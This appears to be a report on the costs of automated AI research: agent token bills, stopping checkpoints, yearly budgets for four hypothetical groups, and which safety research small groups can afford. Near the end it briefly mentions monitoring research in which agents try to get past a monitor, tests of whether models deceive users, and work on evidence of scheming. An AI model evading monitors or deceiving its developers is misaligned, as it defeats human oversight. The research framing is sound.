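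The optimists have the better evidence on the narrow question of what a successful task costs in tokens. Bills have grown mainly because models now complete longer tasks. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks they can complete would still have doubled about every three months.

But the 3% covers only successful attempts at tasks designed to be scored, and it excludes experiment compute and human checking, so it is not the price of research. Suppose a task would take a person ten hours and cost $600, while one agent attempt costs $18. At the model's 50% horizon, a success takes two attempts on average, or $36 if a failure costs as much as a success. If a program can recognise the success for free, the agent costs 6% as much as the person. If a researcher has to spend two hours checking each attempt, the total rises to $276, or 46%. At 4.7 hours of checking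 per attempt, the agent costs as much as the person.

A group can use the typical token bill to plan its total spending and the allowance to set a spending cap for each run. Token bills vary so widely that a cap at the typical cost would stop many of the longer runs that would have succeeded.

### People who work with agents

In the tests above, agents mostly worked without human help, whereas many researchers step in to correct their agents. METR expects a person who uses an agent sensibly to do better than either would alone, but it also cites evidence that AI help can make people less productive.

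The size of the benefit is hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that its comparisons of developers working with and without AI were probably missing the most enthusiastic users. Fewer developers were willing to take part because they expected so much from AI that they did not want to work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, METR gave every participant AI help and chose the model at random. Participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

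The 3.6 hours saved are worth $216 at $60 an hour, or $540 at $150, while the whole example run costs $10.13 on Fable 5.2. When a person works alongside the agent, the better model can easily pay for itself, even if a cheaper one would be good enough for the same agent left alone overnight. But this was a single task with an easily measured score, and the speed-up could be much smaller for choosing a question or interpreting a strange result. The pilot also compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with using no AI.

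Evidence from a whole company is similarly encouraging and uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. The two figures measure different things, but a group that judged its agents by the amount of code they wrote would probably greatly overestimate how much they helped its research.

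### When to stop

Agents are poor judges of when to stop. In the shadow evaluations, they quit after producing bad papers, with most of their money unspent. METR's software had to keep prompting its agents to continue, and GPT-5.5 then produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. It is better for people to set the checkpoints before a project starts.

The percentages below refer to the money for tokens and experiments. Audit money should be separate so that a long search can't use it up. In the worked budget, tokens and experiments come to $1,521 for 20 runs, so the checkpoints fall after two, ten and twenty runs.

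#### At 10%

The group should first check whether the project can produce a true answer. It should run the standard method several times to see how much the score varies by chance, then repeat the agent's first claimed gain. If the gain disappears, the group should fix the test before the agent continues. In the AlphaLab project, the cheapest model used its whole budget before it found that it had never coded the scoring measure correctly.

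The same person should compare the agent's plan with the original question. Both agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, or 7% of their time. A researcher who checked on them at the 10% mark could have redirected them to those aims with more than five days left.

#### At 50%

If, halfway through the budget, the gain since the 25% mark (after retesting) has cost more than a person would have charged for it, the agent should stop and a person should take over. In METR's run with GPT-5.5, the agent made almost no progress between $2,500 and $5,000, so stopping it at $5,000 would have saved the other half of the budget.

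When there is no score, a researcher can look at whether the agent has changed its approach since the first check and whether reviewers are still making the same objections. If reviewers are repeating their objections, continuing the run is unlikely to help.

The expected yield in the worked budget is three promising results from 20 runs. Even if that estimate is right, there is a 20% chance that the first ten runs produce none, so a lack of results at this point is not strong evidence that the estimate is wrong. Ten more runs from the same brief may well repeat the same ideas, though, so the group should change the brief before paying for them.

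#### At 100%

The default should be to stop, audit the best results and calculate the cost of each one that holds up. If 20 runs have produced nothing promising, the original expectation was probably too high, since it implied only a 4% chance of that outcome. An extension needs its own budget and a justification other than the money already spent or an agent's report that it is close to a result.

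Spending more makes sense when the gains that hold up on retesting are still rising and checking results is cheap. For example, a search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture might cost $15 per run, with a program checking each answer for free and one run in a hundred succeeding. Each success would then cost an average of $1,500, as much as 25 hours of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, which may be a bargain. If each attempt instead needed a ten-hour audit by the researcher, each success would cost $61,500.

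For an open-ended question, the next few hundred dollars are usually better spent on a researcher's time than on more agent runs. A researcher paid $60 an hour can spend five hours narrowing the question, finding a proper dataset or devising a test that would settle it, and a short run may then be enough. It is also worth retrying a question the agent failed on when a much better model comes out, because a stronger agent may find things the old one would have missed however many times it ran.

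## How much automated research different groups can afford

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

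The dollar amounts are list prices, and The Rundown AI points out that readers cannot tell from them what OpenAI pays internally. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The 3.1 figure measures only running time, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as three days of research output for each human day.

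OpenAI's figures give little information about the price of an hour of agent work. Dividing $600 by 3.1 gives $194 per agent-workday, but this is too low because it mixes a median with an organisation-wide total. The total depends on the mean, which a few heavy users pull far above the median. If the top tenth of researchers each use at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the mean is at least $940 and an agent-workday costs at least $303, or $38 an hour. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern for skewed data, the mean is about $3,800 and an agent-hour costs about $150.

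OpenAI's chart shows how fast use has grown. Willison (2026) read the median as about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### What $100,000 buys

The table converts $100,000 into research at several of the prices in earlier sections.

| What the money buys | Price used | Amount | Not included |
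|---|---|---|---|
| Example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, December price | $14.86 | 6,700 | experiments, checking |
| Example runs on GPT-6 Astra, September price | about $30 | 3,300 | experiments, checking |
| Agent-hours at the cost of Anthropic's April study | $22 | 4,500 | checking |
| Open-ended projects like those in the shadow evaluations | $3,000 | 33 | processors, expert review |
| Sycophancy projects like the worked budget | $5,175 | 19 | writing the paper |
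| Days of tokens at OpenAI's median | $600 | 167 | experiments, checking |
| Days of tokens at OpenAI's 90th percentile | $7,000 | 14 | experiments, checking |

The 33 projects assume that each agent spends its whole allowance. Judging by the shadow evaluations, the money might buy 33 rejections.

Someone would also have to read the 6,700 example runs. A first look at half an hour each would take 3,350 hours and cost about $200,000 at $60 an hour, twice the price of the tokens. OpenAI's researchers must have the same problem. At September prices, $600 a day paid for about 20 example runs, which would take 10 hours to look through. The $7,000 paid for more than 230, too many for anyone to read in a day. The heaviest users presumably leave most of the checking to automated tests and other agents.

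Even so, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Four yearly budgets

This section compares four groups by how many projects like the sycophancy project each could run in a year. That project uses $341 of tokens, 520 GPU-hours and 55 hours of human time, and writing the paper might take another 100 hours. Dividing a group's yearly supply of each resource by the amount one project uses gives the number of projects that resource can support, and the resource with the smallest number runs out first. The groups are invented, but the two larger budgets draw on published accounts and tax filings.

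#### A doctoral student with credits only

Suppose a student has $1,000 of donated API credits, 2,000 GPU-hours on a campus cluster, and half of a 1,850-hour working year for agent projects.

| Resource | Yearly supply | One project uses | Projects supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **API credits (run out first)** | $1,000 | $341 | 2.9 |
| Campus processors | 2,000 GPU-hours | 520 GPU-hours | 3.8 |
| Student's time | 925 hours | 155 hours | 6.0 |

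The student's token budget runs out first, but with another $320 for tokens, the cluster's processors would become the limit. A $30,000 award would therefore add less than one project a year unless the student also found more processors. Rate limits would delay the student by hours but would not reduce the number of projects. OpenAI's lowest tier allows about ten of the example agents to run at once, so a project's 20 runs could go in two batches.

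When the research needs few processors, a subscription can provide much more agent use than the same money would buy at API prices. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe an experiment at Purdue University that ran on four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. They gave agents a topic or a whole field, along with the relevant papers and software, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. In the first four weeks the agents used more than $15,000 of tokens at API prices, about 19 times the subscription fees.

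The agents produced notes or drafts for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed eight programmes of catalysis experiments. Usage caps limited their output, and they spent most of the time waiting for the caps to reset. One provider also reset its caps several times during the period, so another group might get less for the same fee.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have reviewed only part of the output. They have found no major scientific error in that part, and a computer has verified some of the proofs. They estimate that a full review would take about 160 days, at three working days per item. At $60 an hour, that is $76,000 of work to check what $800 of subscriptions produced. A student who copied this approach would first reach the usage cap, then spend most of a year checking which results were worth keeping.

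#### A university group on one grant

The university group has $4,226 a year left in its grant for tokens, a free allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours, and two doctoral students who each spend half their working time on agent projects.

| Resource | Yearly supply | Projects supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $4,226 | 12.4 |
| **Allocated processors (run out first)** | 5,000 GPU-hours | 9.6 |
| Students' time | 1,850 hours | 11.9 |

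GPUs run out first, but the limits set by students' time and tokens are not much higher. Renting GPUs for one more project would cost $1,534, or $2,378 with 55% overheads. If the GPU allocation were twice as large, students' time would run out first, and tokens soon after.

Processors would be a much tighter constraint on larger experiments. One project the size of the Dublin image classifier would use almost half of the allocation, and a single run of OpenRSI's image-generation task would exceed it.

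A theoretical physics group may need no graphics processors but can still run short of tokens. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-funded theory group as an adviser, a postdoc and several students. It argues that access to frontier models and computing is beyond a single lead researcher's budget and varies too much between universities.

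#### A safety nonprofit of about 20 people

Tax filings show how much safety nonprofits' budgets vary. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists expenses of $2.9 million in 2024 for Redwood Research, down from $12.6 million in 2023. Redwood took in only about $22,000 in 2024 and covered the rest from its reserves. It ended the year with $6.5 million, enough for a little over two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

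FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, spent $2.8 million in 2023, according to Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, an extract from its tax filing. It has since grown to more than 30 staff. In 2025 it won funding commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

A nonprofit with 20 people and $5 million a year falls between these cases. In the budget below, $600,000 goes to tokens and processors, the same amount as the July 2026 grant for a "compute budget" listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

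| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 × $180,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Office, travel, insurance and accounting | | $500,000 |
| Processors | 152,500 GPU-hours × $2.95 | $450,000 |
| Tokens | 10,100 example runs × $14.86 | $150,000 |
| Reserve | | $300,000 |
| Total | | $5,000,000 |

If 12 of the nonprofit's 20 people do research full time, they have 22,200 hours a year, enough for 143 of the small projects. The $600,000 would cover tokens and processors for 320. Because researchers' time runs out before the money does, the nonprofit would do better to run larger experiments than more of them. With 143 projects, it can afford about $4,200 of tokens and processors for each, more than twice what the sycophancy project uses.

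The token budget is $50 a day for each researcher, about what OpenAI's median researcher used in April. Matching the August median would cost the nonprofit $1.8 million a year, as much as it pays ten of its staff. Matching the 90th percentile would cost $21 million, more than four times its entire budget.

Two people who each spent $7,000 a day would use $294,000 in a month with 21 working days, more than the $200,000 a month that OpenAI allows on its highest standard tier.

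#### A large evaluator

METR is the best public example of a large independent evaluator. It had revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. About half of the spending went to salaries, not counting benefits and payroll taxes.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. The hypothetical evaluator below spends about two and a half times what METR spent in 2024 and also receives free tokens worth $1.5 million at list prices.

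| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 × $250,000 | $12,500,000 |
| Office, travel, security and legal advice | | $2,000,000 |
| Paid participants and outside experts | | $1,500,000 |
| Processors | 678,000 GPU-hours × $2.95 | $2,000,000 |
| Tokens, beyond the free ones | | $500,000 |
| Reserve | | $1,500,000 |
| Total | | $20,000,000 |

The sycophancy project is too small to be a useful unit here, so this estimate uses METR's speedrun study, which gave six models up to $10,000 each, or $60,000 in total, most of it for experiments. If a fifth of that goes on tokens, the evaluator's cash and free tokens would cover about 52 such studies a year. But if each study takes four people three months, its 30 technical staff can complete only 30 studies a year, so staff time is again the limit.

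Hiring more people is also harder than buying more tokens. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that companies' safety arguments are becoming more complex and depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to compete on pay for people who might otherwise work at those companies. The 2024 filing lists technical staff who earned between about $145,000 and $270,000, including pay from related organisations. Hiring one more person at $250,000 costs the evaluator as much as 16,800 example runs.

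### If prices, use or credits change

The next table shows how three changes would affect the four budgets. In the first, token prices halve. In the second, each project or study uses ten times as many tokens, while its experiments and checking stay the same. In the third, donated credits and free tokens end. The two larger groups can move money between tokens and processors.

| Group | As budgeted | Token prices halve | Token use grows tenfold | Free tokens end |
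|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, projects | 2.9 (tokens) | 3.8 (GPUs) | 0.3 (tokens) | 0 (tokens) |
| University group, projects | 9.6 (GPUs) | 9.6 (GPUs) | 1.2 (tokens) | 9.6 (GPUs) |
| Safety nonprofit, projects | 143 (people) | 143 (people) | 121 (money for compute and tokens) | 143 (people) |
| Large evaluator, studies | 30 (people) | 30 (people) | 24 (money for compute and tokens) | 30 (people) |

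Cheaper tokens help only the student, because the other three groups run out of something else first. If token use per project rises tenfold, all four groups can run fewer projects. Of the two small groups, the university group loses more, falling from almost ten projects a year to one.

ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents on September 5. Over roughly the same months, the dollar value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use quadrupled. The article also reports that Uber spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and then introduced caps. A group that plans around falling prices should therefore also limit its use.

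Supply may not keep up with use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If use grew tenfold everywhere in the same time, prices could rise.

Losing free tokens would stop the student's projects unless the student could run an open-weight model on the cluster or pay for a subscription. It would hardly affect the number of studies the evaluator could run, because its $2.5 million in cash would still cover 41, more than the roughly 30 its staff could handle. If each study also used ten times as many tokens, the evaluator could afford only about 15.

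Training programmes are also exposed to these costs. OpenAI donated ChatGPT Pro and Codex access in March to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values the donation at $120,000, enough to buy 50 people a $200-a-month plan for a year.

An evaluator could pay for tokens it now gets free, but it could not buy access to unreleased systems if a company withdrew it. To limit its financial dependence on AI companies, FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The same cap would allow the example nonprofit up to $500,000 from such developers.

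### Whether agents narrow or widen the gap

Agents let small groups do more than they could before. The university group's $4,226 would buy about 70 hours of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, or more than 1,000 agent-hours at the $4 an hour that Anthropic paid for tokens in its August study. At that rate, a group could match OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per person for about $25,000 a year. The group would match only the running time, though, because OpenAI's agents appear to use far more tokens per hour.

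Some tasks cost so little that differences in budget hardly matter. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) puts the token cost of a full 16-stage social-science research pipeline at $5 to $15. It describes even this cost as a real barrier at poor institutions, along with the technical skills needed to set up the software. Still, a group that can pay for 20 runs can try most of the ideas a small team could evaluate in a term.

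Factors other than cost also limit use inside OpenAI. Half of its research organisation used less than about a twelfth of what the top tenth used, even though all of them worked for the company that sells the tokens. Kahn interprets this to mean that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them more hesitantly. A student who is good at directing agents may therefore get more from $1,000 than an inexperienced researcher gets from $10,000.

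The gap may be widening, partly because company spending can grow faster than academic budgets. OpenAI's median rose from about $50 to $600 a day within five months, whereas a university group may have to keep the same token budget for the three or four years of its grant. Companies also get the best models first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI's staff had several weeks to build their work around GPT-6 Astra before outsiders could buy it.

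Large budgets have also produced results that small ones have not. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the run would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars. The example nonprofit could have spent its entire yearly budget on that one problem. Expertise can replace some of the spending, though. The day before OpenAI's announcement, two mathematicians who had worked with Claude and Codex for about a year published related results on other fluid equations.

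The dispute is largely about how quickly extra spending stops producing extra results. The nonprofit's researchers each have $50 of tokens a day, a twelfth of OpenAI's August median. If results rise in proportion to spending, each of them gets 8% as much from agents as the median OpenAI researcher. If results rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the results, each gets 29% as much. If agents produce no more useful ideas after the first $50, each gets as much as the median OpenAI researcher.

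METR's speedrun supports the more optimistic assumptions, since GPT-5.5 made almost no progress with the last $7,000 of its budget. But the speedrun tested one agent on one well-studied problem, using a model that is no longer the best. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that for a fixed model, more computation reliably solves harder problems. A company can also spread its money over thousands of problems, so it can keep gaining overall even as returns fall on each one.

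Even under the square-root assumption, a small group would fall further behind if the companies' use grew quickly. If OpenAI's use rose tenfold and the nonprofit's stayed the same, the 29% would fall to 9%. Lower prices would not help if both spent the savings on more tokens, because the ratio of their token use would stay the same.

The gap in spending is therefore almost certainly growing. The gap in results is likely to grow fastest where a program can check the work, because a company can then get more findings by buying more tokens, without hiring more people. It should grow more slowly where a person has to read everything, because each researcher's reading time is limited, even at OpenAI.

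Researchers with larger budgets may still have an advantage in their careers. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that two equally able researchers with different budgets will produce different amounts of work, and that hiring committees will credit the difference to the researchers. They propose that institutions stop counting papers and consider providing computation as a shared resource, as they do libraries.

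Internet2's *Sean O'Brien on the Rising Costs of AI in Higher Education* reports a similar worry about a long-term divide between universities that can afford AI and those that can't. Internet2 runs shared technology services for American universities. O'Brien recommends that universities set rules for AI use now, before costs get out of control.

Fleming and colleagues want particle theorists to pool their access to models and computing. They cite USQCD as a precedent, an organisation that American physicists formed when supercomputers for lattice field theory were becoming too expensive and complicated for individual universities. Its members share the technology but choose their own research questions. A pool for agents could also hold shared tests and records of past runs, including failures. If ten groups each plan to test the same five models on the same task, running the tests once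 and sharing the results could save up to 90% of their combined cost.

### Which safety research fits a small budget

Testing how public models behave is among the cheapest kinds of safety research. Suppose a group wants to know whether a model deceives users in simulated conversations. Each conversation starts with a 5,000-token prompt and has 20 turns that add 1,000 tokens each, and the model writes 400 of the tokens in each turn. With caching, a conversation costs about 61 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so a thousand cost about $610, or roughly twice that if a second model of the same price plays the user. A researcher could read 100 transcripts in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each. Even the doctoral student could afford a smaller version of this test.

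Monitoring research also suits small groups. Researchers plant failures in records of an agent's work and measure how many a monitor catches. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such work is a good use of agents because most of its problems have a clear score. One team of agents can also try to get past the monitor while another improves it.

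The university group can also afford several small training studies a year, such as work on making open-weight models less sycophantic or on how these models represent information. The main risk, as in Anthropic's April study, is that a method may not work on a larger model.

Research on training at larger scale soon becomes too expensive. One attempt at OpenRSI's post-training task would use four times the university group's yearly allocation. The nonprofit could pay for seven attempts with its entire processor budget, which would allow for few failed ideas or repeated measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside group cannot train one to check a company's account of how its training affected safety.

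*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly argues that groups without industrial computing power can still study efficient methods, smaller models and applications, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. This is a serious loss for safety research, because those claims most need an independent check. Some checks depend more on access than on money. An evaluator with early access to a model and its training records can examine a company's argument without training any models, which a richer group without that access could not do.

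Some projects start small but could make good use of far more money. A million of the simulated conversations would cost about $610,000 on Fable 5.2, slightly more than Epoch AI's compute grant. The post from Apollo Research proposes grants that grow in stages for such work. The first might provide $5 million for a year, with $3 million for computing and $2 million for salaries and overheads. If the group showed that spending more on its method kept improving an agreed measure of safety, the funder would provide $14 million and then $108 million, of which $100 million would go on scaling up the method.

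The last stage would cost as much as a year of tokens for 57 researchers at OpenAI's 90th percentile of use, and 13 times METR's total spending in 2024. Few nonprofits could afford it without changing completely. A risk acknowledged in the post is that groups may improve the measure without improving safety. That is a good reason to reserve money for independent tests at every stage, since a method that finds 10,000 "dangerous behaviours" is of little use if most of them are variations of one harmless quirk.

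Conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a model is scheming against its developers, needs almost no computing. According to the post, current models are surprisingly weak at it, giving some answer rather than a good one. METR's November test of model-designed evaluations suggests the same. Until models improve, a company with millions of dollars' worth of tokens has little advantage in this work over two people who understand the problem well.
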